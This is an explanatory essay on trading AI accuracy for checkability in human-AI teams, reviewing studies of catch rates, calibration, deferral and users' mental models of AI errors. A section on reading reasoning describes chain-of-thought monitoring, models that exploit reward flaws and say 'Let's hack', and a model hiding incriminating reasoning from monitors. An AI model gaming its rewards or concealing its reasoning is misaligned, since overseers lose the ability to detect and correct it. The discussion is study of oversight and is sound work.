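# Trading Accuracy for Checkability: From Human-AI Teams to the Oversight of Advanced AI

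## What it means to be able to check an AI's work

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that produce a decision or a piece of work together, with the person responsible for the result. Examples include a lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot and a loan officer who sees a program's estimate of credit risk before deciding. The quality of the results depends on how often the AI is right and how often the person notices when it is wrong. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the person finds. An escaped error is one that stays in the finished work.

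Suppose that the person never rejects a correct answer and puts right every error they find. Then

final error rate = (1 − AI accuracy) × (1 − catch rate).

Checkability is how well a checker can accept an AI's correct answers and reject its incorrect ones. A difference in checkability could lead a less accurate AI to leave fewer mistakes in the finished work. If an AI is 95% accurate and its user catches 10% of its errors, mistakes remain in 4.5% of the finished answers. If another AI is 90% accurate and its user catches 80% of its errors, mistakes remain in only 2%. The second AI makes twice as many errors, but fewer than half as many remain after checking. Its user would need to catch only 55% of its errors to match the first AI's result.

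### What the arithmetic leaves out

*Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on choosing which AI answers to send for review, proves a related formula. It gives the error rate among unreviewed answers only, so it divides the product above by the share of answers left unreviewed. If 10% of answers are wrong, and a reviewer checks a quarter of all answers and catches 80% of the errors, about 2.7% of the unreviewed answers are wrong. Under both formulas, raising the catch rate helps most where errors are common. Raising it by ten percentage points removes one error per hundred answers from the 90% accurate system and half an error from the 95% accurate system.

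The simple formula ignores false alarms. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that unless false alarms are limited or penalized, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything. Catching an error also doesn't supply the right answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical image-labelling AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations let people tell perfectly when it is right. Avery, who labels 80% of images correctly alone, reaches 82% with its help, and Blake goes from 50% to 55%. Both catch every AI error, so the simple formula would give both an error rate of zero.

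Both effects fit into a longer formula. Let the person redo every answer they reject, and get a share h of those right. The final error rate becomes

(1 − A)(1 − C) + (1 − h) × [(1 − A)C + A × F],

where A is the AI's accuracy, C the catch rate and F the share of correct answers that the person wrongly rejects. Now give the 90% system a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the 95% system, whose user seldom objects to anything, a rate of 1%. The less accurate system still comes out ahead if the person gets more than about 84% of the redone answers right. With a weaker person it loses. So the opening example holds for a competent checker and can reverse for a poor one.

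An 80% catch rate is also higher than some studies have found. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one piece of AI reasoning about a moral scenario, usually with a planted flaw. People flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the missing steps. They also flagged 15.5% of the reasoning that had no flaw. Moral judgments are awkward to check for errors, so these rates may not generalize to code or arithmetic. The differences between kinds of error are harder to dismiss because they arose within one task and one set of participants.

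The effort of checking matters too. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer checked AI-drafted company briefs with a tool that showed one line of a company's financial statement at a time, so that nine lookups covered every line. The reviewer was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. On those figures, checking every line was worthwhile only when the stated error rate was above 4.5%. A full accounting therefore uses team utility, which is the value of the team's final decisions minus the losses from mistakes and the human effort spent.

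In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About three-quarters of those who answered the question about checking AI output said they do it at least some of the time. This figure doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch, because someone who checks now and then can still miss most of the mistakes.

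Over-reliance is accepting AI output that one should have rejected or checked. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it as a behaviour, separate from the feeling of trust. Examples include a programmer accepting generated code with a security hole, and the lawyers who filed a brief citing six court cases that a language model had made up. The definition depends on what "should have" means. Fok describes a person who is right 60% of the time and defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the AI turns out to be wrong this time, deferring was a mistake under a definition based on outcomes, but sensible under one based on what the person could expect beforehand. The second definition seems better.

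### Predicting where the AI fails

"Checkable" can mean at least three things. One is that the user can tell in advance which cases the AI is likely to get wrong. In Fok's example, a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but can go wrong in a snowy landscape, so experienced photographers override it there. They can tell from the kind of scene, without inspecting the exposure the camera chose.

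*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a user's mental model of an AI as sorting every possible input into those the user trusts the AI to handle and those the user does not. Real users build a rough version of this model from limited experience, which is easier when the AI's errors are predictable. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a user study with a combat game in which researchers planted failures in the AI. One fault appeared only when an enemy stood in the bottom-left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood a fault like this could lure the enemy elsewhere and keep using the AI.

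Ordinary AI errors cluster as well, though less neatly. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of language models on basic tasks, about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. Knowing this could make a user warier of answers about pictures. But to decide whether to check such an answer, the user would need to know how often answers about pictures are wrong, which this figure doesn't measure.

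Stated confidence can help where experience is lacking, provided it is calibrated, meaning that it matches actual accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers an AI gives at 80% confidence should be right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 language models and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing among four options and always stating 25%.

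ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, which got 82.7% right, did not have the best score. That finding is thin, because the top two models both round to 0.103. Their human tester makes the point better. This one volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, got only 70.5% right and scored 0.105. The Brier score rewards being right as well as being calibrated, so the tester must have made up the lost ground by separating solid answers from guesses.

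### Verifying a given answer

Checkable can also mean that the user can tell whether a particular answer is correct. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and shows the sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer in seconds without knowing how accurate the AI has been in the past. Fok contrasts this with an AI that labels a film review positive and highlights the phrases that influenced the label. The highlights may accurately show how the AI reached its label, but they don't show that the label is right. In this example it is wrong, because the reviewer praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible.

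Some answers can be checked in only one direction. A path drawn through a maze proves that the maze has a way out, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is none, since another route may exist.

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines checkability as the combination of two properties from the theory of computation, completeness and soundness. A checker is complete if it accepts correct answers and sound if it rejects incorrect ones, even those that someone or something has made look right. A checker that rejects everything is perfectly sound but not complete at all. Catching most everyday mistakes isn't enough for soundness, because a checker that spots honest slips may still accept an error designed to pass. Neither people nor language models meet these standards perfectly outside formal domains, so Kirchner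 and colleagues work with approximate versions.

*The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using even with full review if checking an output takes much less work than producing it, such as when software copies fields out of documents, but not if checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision. It advises buyers to ask how accurate a tool is, and also whether it signals when it is wrong and whether they can trace its citations.

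Verification can work well even where prediction works badly. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that survived an audit, its average stated chance of success was 62%, which was far too high, as it resolved only nine (10%). The forecasts still had some value as a ranking, since it resolved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70.

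The researchers could check the finished proofs with Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. A mathematician with no idea which conjectures would be settled could therefore still verify a proof once it was finished. Lean certifies only the formal statement, so the researchers had to confirm separately that each statement matched the original conjecture. Some of the proofs also assume geometric facts because Lean's library lacks the theory behind them. The forecasts came before the attempts, so they are not quite the same as confidence in a completed answer.

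### Reading the reasoning

In the remaining sense, an AI's work is checkable if an overseer can read the reasoning behind it. The overseer is the person or system responsible for finding and stopping an AI's errors or misconduct. Kirchner and colleagues use the example of courts, which write opinions explaining the grounds for their decisions. A reader may find those grounds improper even when the verdict is right. The opinion may also leave out the judge's actual reasons.

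The closest thing an AI has to a written opinion is its chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. Reasoning models are language models that developers train to do this, largely by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded. All major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Outcome-only training rewards only the final answer, so the reward doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the reasoning.

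An overseer may want to read this text even when the answer is easy to verify, because a model can misbehave and still give a correct answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, note that models which exploit a flaw in their training reward, or manipulate data, often say so in their reasoning, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". The paper also warns that the text is incomplete, and that a model could do the incriminating part of its reasoning without writing it down. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought.

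Readable reasoning can still mislead. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility, whether a person can follow the text, from faithfulness, whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured something close to faithfulness. They restarted small models many times from each step of their own reasoning and recorded how often the restarts led to the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps about a possible error looked almost identical, but one made no difference while the other raised the chance of reaching the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%. AI judges reading only the text did better than a simple baseline at finding the steps that mattered, but fell far short of the best score the measurements would allow. Du and colleagues did not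 test people, who might do better or worse.

People's sense of what helps them is also an unreliable guide. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people AI reasoning in six formats, some of it with a planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct examples. With a format that sets out a plan and then carries it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct examples. Yet the planned format got the most votes as overall favourite. It led by only 13 votes to 11, so the vote shows little more than that participants didn't favour the format that worked better. The gap in performance is much larger, though it comes from the same small sample, recruited in university classes.

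Evidence about one kind of checkability therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another. An experiment in which users learn an AI's weak spots doesn't show whether they could verify a proof, and a model can write clear solutions without revealing why it chose them. Kirchner and colleagues similarly note that it is possible to have legible answers without explanations of a model's inner reasoning, and vice versa.

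### The trade

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) argued in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that predictable performance may be worth a slight sacrifice in accuracy. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the task alone. The person takes the AI's stated confidence at face value, so the argument depends on that confidence being well calibrated. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* similarly suggested, from a game study, that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better partner than a complex and more capable one.

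Developers of language models now face a version of the same choice. They can train a model to write solutions that are easier to check but somewhat less accurate (the legibility tax), or use extra computing power on a model whose reasoning is easier to monitor (the monitorability tax). But while the loan officer can usually work through an application without the software, the overseer of an advanced AI may be unable to do the task at all, and may face errors that training has made more convincing. When is it worth giving up accuracy for checkability, and is the answer for human-AI teams still right for advanced AI?

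## When a less accurate model makes a better teammate

The case for giving up some accuracy rests on a small decision model that Bansal and colleagues built for AI advice in areas such as lending and medicine. The user either accepts the AI's answer or solves the task alone, so nobody inspects the answer for mistakes and the decision model has no catch rate. It represents checkability only through the AI's stated confidence, and the user can tell from that confidence which answers are risky.

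### Accept or solve

A correct final decision earns 1 point and a mistake costs β points. Solving the task alone costs a further λ in time and effort, and a user who does so is right with probability a. Accepting costs no effort. If the AI is calibrated, its confidence c is also its chance of being right, and the two options are worth on average

accept: c − (1 − c)β = (1 + β)c − β

solve: a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ.

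A rational user takes whichever is larger. Requiring the first to be at least as large as the second, cancelling −β and dividing by 1 + β gives the rule

accept if c ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

The threshold rises with the user's skill and the penalty for mistakes, and falls as solving takes more effort. Expected team utility is the average, over all cases, of the utility of the option the user takes.

Below the threshold, the user solves the case alone, so its value doesn't depend on the AI. If the AI improves from 55% to 70% on these cases, it becomes more accurate but the team gains nothing.

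### Two calibrated models

Suppose λ = 0.5, β = 1 and a = 1. The user is never wrong, but solving a case by hand uses up half the value of a correct answer. The threshold is then 0.75, and solving is worth 0.5.

Two invented models, both calibrated, answer the same 100 cases. Model 1 gives 40 answers with 100% confidence, all of them right, and 60 with 74% confidence. Model 2 gives 70 answers with 95% confidence and 30 with 50% confidence.

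| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Cases the user accepts | 40 | 70 |
| Cases the user solves | 60 | 30 |
| Mistakes in the finished work | 0 | 3.5 |
| Team utility per case | 0.70 | 0.78 |

With Model 1, the team earns 40 × 1 + 60 × 0.5 = 70 points, because the model's accuracy on most answers is one percentage point too low for the team to gain by accepting them. With Model 2, each accepted answer is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 points on average, so the team earns 70 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.5 = 78.

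The team with Model 2 makes more mistakes, though. Its user accepts 3.5 wrong answers, which lowers the score by 7 points because each one loses a point instead of earning one. The user also avoids the work of solving 30 cases, which is worth 15 points. The less accurate model is the better teammate in this example because it saves labour, but Model 1 is better for anyone who cares only about errors in the finished work.

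The ranking also depends on the user's accuracy and the stakes, so a developer must know both to tell which model is the better teammate. If the user is right less than about 85% of the time, Model 1 is better with the other parameters unchanged, because the threshold drops below 74% and the user accepts everything Model 1 recommends. Model 1 is also better if the user is always right but β is above about 3.3, because the occasional errors among Model 2's confident answers then do too much harm.

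### Training for the team

Bansal and colleagues tried this with linear models and small neural networks on six datasets, some synthetic and others about topics such as credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. They compared ordinary training, which minimizes log-loss, with training that maximizes expected team utility. Log-loss penalizes a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the right answer, and it counts every case, whether or not the user would rely on the AI there.

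The table shows expected team utility for the linear models on three datasets, averaged over 50 runs, with λ = 0.5. In each cell, the first number comes from ordinary training and the second from training for the team.

| | a = 1, β = 1 | a = 0.8, β = 1 | a = 1, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (deaths in hospital) | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.625 → 0.752 | 0.543 → 0.543 |
| Scenario1 (synthetic) | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.224 → 0.548 | 0.500 → 0.500 |
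| Fico (credit risk) | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.481 → 0.500 |
| User working alone | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

On MIMIC and Scenario1, the models changed as the theory predicts. They became less accurate on uncertain cases, which the user would solve anyway, and made more high-confidence predictions, with more correct answers among those the user would accept.

The results on Fico were different. The ordinary linear model was 73% accurate, yet the team scored 0.487 with it, slightly less than a perfect user scores alone. Training the model for team performance raised the score to 0.500 by making the model uncertain about everything, so it gave no usable advice and the user solved every case. That may well be the right outcome for a perfect user with a mediocre model, but it is a reason to leave the AI out and only weak evidence for giving up accuracy to gain predictability.

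On all six datasets the gain was largest for the least accurate user, with a = 0.8. Working alone, such a user scores only 0.1 per case, which leaves more for the AI to add. The effect of β is less clear. Bansal and colleagues report that gains diminish on most datasets as the penalty for mistakes rises, but in their figures the gain is smaller at β = 5 than at β = 1 on only three of the six. On a German credit dataset the gain rose from zero to 0.118, but the team still scored 0.485, less than the user alone.

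### The gains were mostly in the formula

Expected utility usually rose, but utility calculated from actual outcomes fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons (six datasets, each with two kinds of model). Bansal and colleagues calculated this utility by adding a point for each right decision and subtracting β for each wrong one.

The two measures can differ because the training formula scores an accepted answer by the probability that the model gave to the true label. With β = 1, a correct answer that the model states at 80% confidence scores 0.6. If training pushes the confidence to 100%, the answer scores 1, although the user accepts the same correct answer in both cases.

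The formula can also undervalue good advice. Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 yes-or-no questions with 80% confidence. It gives the true label a probability of 0.8 in 80 cases and 0.2 in the other 20. The average is 0.68, which gives a score of 0.36 under the formula. But accepting the answers actually yields 80 right and 20 wrong, or 0.60 per case. That is better than the 0.5 from solving the questions oneself, even though the formula's score is lower. This may be partly why the ordinary Fico model looked worse than no AI, and why training made its successor always uncertain.

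Another possible cause was the optimizer. Training improves a model by small steps in whichever direction raises the score, but below the threshold the score is flat, so no direction raises it. Bansal and colleagues tested this explanation with an exhaustive search over classifiers on two-dimensional data, which can't get stuck in that way, and the mismatch persisted. When they searched directly for the highest utility from actual outcomes, they found classifiers that did better on that measure, so better teammates existed and the training target was leading away from them. They also tried another loss function, which brought marginal improvements at best.

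The experiments show that training can raise the formula's score, but it remains doubtful whether the team's decisions got better. The preprint's answer to the question in its title is "No", but the answer in the published version's abstract, "not necessarily", fits the results better.

The study also had no human participants. It assumes that users are perfectly rational, take the model's confidence at face value and are equally accurate on every case. Real users learn from experience where an AI tends to fail, and they vary how carefully they check. Bansal and colleagues warn that their accept-or-solve policy could be dangerous in practice, because a model with a good record can still make high-confidence errors when conditions change.

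### A test with people

Mahmood, Lu and Yin's *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* reports a 2024 randomized experiment that bears more directly on the question. In it, 130 people classified pictures of five everyday objects and five dog breeds with an AI's help. The researchers assumed that people follow advice when they are unsure of their own answer, rather than when the AI is confident. So they trained one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on the pictures that people find hard. They judged difficulty by how much earlier participants had disagreed about similar pictures.

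| | Ordinary AI | Reweighted AI | People with ordinary AI | People with reweighted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All pictures | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The reweighted AI was six percentage points less accurate, but its users were seven points more accurate. It was often wrong about objects, but people can tell a parachute from a petrol pump without help, so they ignored its mistakes. The extra training had moved the AI's errors to pictures where users could spot them. This is better evidence than the earlier experiments provide, because real people made the final decisions and the score measured whether those decisions were correct.

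Mahmood and colleagues stopped training both models at about 65% accuracy, close to what people managed alone, because fully trained models would have been extremely accurate and left people little to contribute. This greatly limits what the experiment can show. It supports the trade for an AI that is roughly as good as its users, but not necessarily for one that is much better.

The reweighted AI could also lose its users' trust by being wrong about easy pictures. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) simulated this in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, with the same kinds of pictures and with data on human accuracy and confidence. They assumed that the chance of people taking advice on a hard picture equals the share of easy pictures on which the AI agrees with them. A model specialized for hard pictures was 61.0% accurate, compared with 69.9% for an ordinary model, but it raised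 the team's accuracy from 69.1% to 70.0%. Training a single model for the team, with this loss of trust built in, raised the team's accuracy to 70.9%. These gains are much smaller than the seven points in Mahmood's experiment, which had real participants, but they depend on the assumed trust rule.

Amin and colleagues then used two specialized models, one that imitates people where they are confident and one for the hard pictures, and showed the user the answer of whichever was more confident. The combination was 82.6% accurate by itself and brought the team to 75.1%. It was both the more accurate AI and the better teammate, so there was no trade-off between the two. But the AI alone still beat the team by more than seven points, so on these numbers, someone who wanted only accuracy would drop the human.

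### Why limited models force a choice

A linear model with two inputs separates the cases with a straight line. Tilting the line to get one group of cases right can put others on the wrong side. Some errors are unavoidable, so the training objective determines which cases the model gets wrong, and training for log-loss can lead to different errors than training for team utility. A neural network has a similar problem if its training is stopped early.

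For a rational user, accuracy and team performance no longer conflict if the model can distinguish enough groups of cases. Suppose a calibrated Model 3 can tell apart every group of cases that either Model 1 or Model 2 can. Its user could make the same decisions as either model's user, and might make better ones. Model 3 would also be at least as accurate as Model 1. A model that gives the true probability for every case, given the information it has, is best for both accuracy and team performance.

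Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, put bounds on this for a system that either answers a case itself or hands it to a person. They compare training the classifier together with the rule for handing over cases against training the classifier alone and adding the rule afterwards. The measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way (three for straight lines in a plane). If the classifier's class has dimension d and the rule's class has dimension r, the extra error from separate training lies between

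1/(d + 1) and r/d,

for the best-chosen classes of those dimensions and the least favourable data. With d = 3 the worst case is at least 25 percentage points. With r = 3 and d = 300 it is at most one. These are worst cases that assume perfect training on unlimited data, so they show how the problem scales and don't predict the loss in any real system.

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, found the same pattern in practice. They trained systems to classify galaxies and to detect spreading breast cancer in tissue slides, and measured a loss that adds a penalty for consulting people to the classification errors. Training for the team cut the loss on galaxies by 39% on average with a one-layer model, but by only 9% with two layers. On the cancer slides, the reduction was 4.5% with one layer, 1.8% with a small two-layer network and 0.03% with a larger one. When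 a missed cancer counted double, the larger network's loss fell by 1.7%, so some benefit can remain when some errors matter more than others. Only 127 slides had the panel's diagnoses, and several of these differences aren't statistically significant.

Even so, one case from the cancer data illustrates the reallocation. Over 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a region with 10% of the slides. Training the model for the team cut its error rate there from 29% to zero, but raised it in another region where the pathologists were almost never wrong. Overall, the loss fell by 2%.

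I expect this source of the trade-off to matter less for today's much larger models, except where they lack data or information that the person has.

The argument from richer models depends on a rational user. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies people who treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own when it partly isn't, and so count the shared evidence twice. If they trust the AI fully and already hold more than half of its evidence, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. The loss is modest. By the paper's formula, a person who is right 76% of the time alone falls to 74.8% at worst. In data from 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with AI help, underweighting the AI was the larger problem. They gave its information only about a quarter of the weight that a rational person would, and GPT-4o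 alone did better than people using it.

### Learning to defer

In the systems that Charusaie and Wilder study, the machine decides which cases go to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" for training such a system as a whole. The model either gives an answer, which becomes the final decision, or outputs PASS, which leaves the decision to the person. The loss on a case is the model's loss if it answers and the person's loss if it passes.

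The older method, rejection learning, gives the model a fixed penalty for each case it passes to a person. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods coincide if the person's loss is the same on every case, but otherwise they can disagree. Suppose a model is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is worse. Rejection learning hands these cases to the doctor because the model is unsure of them, while a system that has learned to defer keeps them because the doctor would make more mistakes.

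Bansal's user decides when to rely on the AI and makes the final decision on every case. If people were equally good at all cases and the AI were calibrated, a deferring system with the same costs would hand people exactly the cases below Bansal's threshold. The approaches differ when human skill varies from case to case, which a single value of *a* can't represent, and when the AI may only advise. For advice-only settings, Mozannar (2024), in *Training Human-AI Teams*, instead trains people to recognize when to rely on the AI.

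Learning to defer needs examples of the person's own decisions. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gives a method for training the classifier and the handover rule from such examples. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proves that the problem is computationally hard even for linear models, finds that existing methods fail in that setting, and offers an exact algorithm. Charusaie and colleagues show that training the classifier separately can work better when a developer has many labelled cases but few human decisions, because the classifier can then learn from all the cases.

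Simulations of deferral usually assume that people handle deferred cases as well as they would without an AI. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested this assumption with conservation data and found that people did significantly better when they were told that the AI had deferred but weren't shown its prediction.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a drawback to having an AI defer in a study of 259 clinicians treating simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. On the conditions where the AI was mostly wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Hiding the predictions and telling clinicians that the model had deferred recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians then withheld needed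 treatment more often than with no AI, even though each had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it defers.

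## Why people work better with errors they can predict

The decision model in the previous section gives the user a confidence figure for every answer. Real users also rely on experience, and over time they form a mental model of the AI, an idea of when it fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) compares this idea with the AI's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Users accept wrong answers when they don't expect the AI to fail, and they reject good advice and do needless work when they expect failures that don't occur.

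### Learning the rule behind the errors

Bansal and colleagues ran a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to find out what makes an error boundary easy to learn. Objects moved along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a button that supplied the right label. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The researchers chose at random what counted as a defect, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

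In the simplest version, Marvin failed only on objects that fitted a rule, such as "small circles", and failed on all of them. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those. The worker then lost more money on small blue circles before learning to override Marvin on those too. From about the 45th round, the worker distrusted Marvin on all small circles and made far fewer mistakes.

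Workers earned more when the AI failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Earnings also tended to fall as the objects gained more visible features, which gave workers more possible patterns of failure to consider.

The consistency of the errors also mattered. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on objects that didn't. Workers found this harder, but the share making the best choice still rose over time. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, the share stayed close to 50%.

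Smaller rewards may be part of the reason, along with confusion. With a 15% failure rate outside the rule, accepting Marvin's advice there is still the right policy, but it earns an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) instead of 4. Workers had much less to gain from finding the rule, and they sometimes lost money by following it. Each version also started with only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, which may have excluded some people who tried honestly and failed to learn.

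Under these payoffs, an error that the worker foresees costs 4 cents in lost earnings, while an unforeseen one costs 20, because the worker loses 16 cents instead of gaining 4. A 75% accurate AI with perfectly predictable errors could therefore earn the worker as much as a 95% accurate AI whose errors followed no pattern, despite making five times as many. This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that the worker knows the rule from the start and that the button is never wrong.

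Bansal and colleagues recommend weighing a small loss of accuracy against the mistakes that a more consistent AI would help users avoid. Their experiments show that equally accurate AIs can produce different team results, which makes the recommendation plausible but doesn't test it. Evidence from a less artificial setting is weaker. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* reports that people who won more often with an AI partner had better estimates of its abilities. Knowing the partner may have helped them win, but skilled players might be better at both winning and judging their partner.

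### When an update moves the errors

A good mental model can become a bad one overnight if the developer replaces the AI. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, also from 2019, Bansal's group showed that a more accurate version can make the team perform worse if it fails on cases where users had learned to trust the old one. They measure the compatibility of an update as

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right.

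Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 90. If the new version's ten errors all fall among the 80 cases that the old one got right, compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5%. If they all fall among the other 20, it is 100%. A buyer can't tell from the accuracy figures alone which update they are getting.

The difference is large under the Marvin game's payoffs. A worker who has learned exactly which 80 cases to accept earns 320 cents with the old version. If the worker keeps accepting the same cases after the less compatible update, they earn 70 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 120 cents. With the fully compatible update they still earn 320 cents, rising to 360 once they discover that ten more cases are safe to accept.

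A worker using the less compatible update can also reach 360 cents after learning where the new errors fall. The harm is therefore temporary for someone who gets quick feedback, as the players did. A doctor who seldom finds out which diagnoses were wrong could keep trusting the AI on cases it gets wrong for much longer.

To make updates more compatible, Bansal's group added a penalty for new errors to the training objective. In its simplest form,

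training loss = loss on all cases + w × loss on the cases the old version got right.

With w = 1, the second group counts double. A larger w protects more of what users have learned, but it can reduce the accuracy of a model with limited capacity, as training for the team did in the previous section. Some of the old version's correct answers will also have been lucky guesses, and preserving those doesn't help users. Here too, the loss of accuracy should shrink as models gain capacity.

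### Overstating confidence

Calibrated confidence should spare users some of this learning, but people don't always use it well. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested whether people make better decisions when advice is shown with exaggerated confidence. Each participant answered 32 questions with two possible answers, all from one of four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing cities, spotting sarcasm or guessing incomes from census data. They marked an answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their own marker.

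The researchers first used data from 246 people to model how users respond to advice. People changed their response only about half the time. The researchers then used the model to find a new confidence scale that would give the best final answers. The new scale changed the confidence shown with the advice, for instance from 70% to 80%, but never changed which answer the advice favoured.

In the test, 50 new participants per task saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) reports that exaggeration improved accuracy by about 2% to 6%, depending on the task. When Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated two of the tasks in Britain, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

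Exaggeration probably helped because people were ignoring advice that was better than their own judgment. The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants, and it was more accurate than individuals on every task. On paintings it was 90% accurate, while people in the first round were 64% accurate alone and 76% accurate after seeing its advice. They would have done better to copy the advice every time than to weigh it, so almost anything that made them follow it more often would have helped. In the researchers' simulations, the benefit of exaggeration fell from 3.1 percentage points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 when it was 75% accurate. If the advice were less accurate than the people using it, exaggeration could easily make their answers worse.

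Exaggerated confidence also gives people less warning that an answer is weak. The fitted model predicted that people were most likely to change their response when the advice was confident and wrong, because most of them had started out right. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to learn that the confidence figures were inflated. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users and don't consider it suitable for practical use. Their result is good evidence that the best-calibrated AI isn't always the best adviser. It doesn't support the case for predictable errors, because the method improved decisions by making people more compliant, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

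### Evidence the user already has

Even a user who knows how reliable an AI is can double count evidence that both of them have used. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and two flags based on separate evidence raise it to 83%. If both flags came from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second would add nothing and the chance would still be 6.5%, but a doctor who took them for independent opinions would believe it was 83%.

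Radiologists do seem to make this mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers took the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. The AI, which saw only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between participants' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but didn't make participants more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

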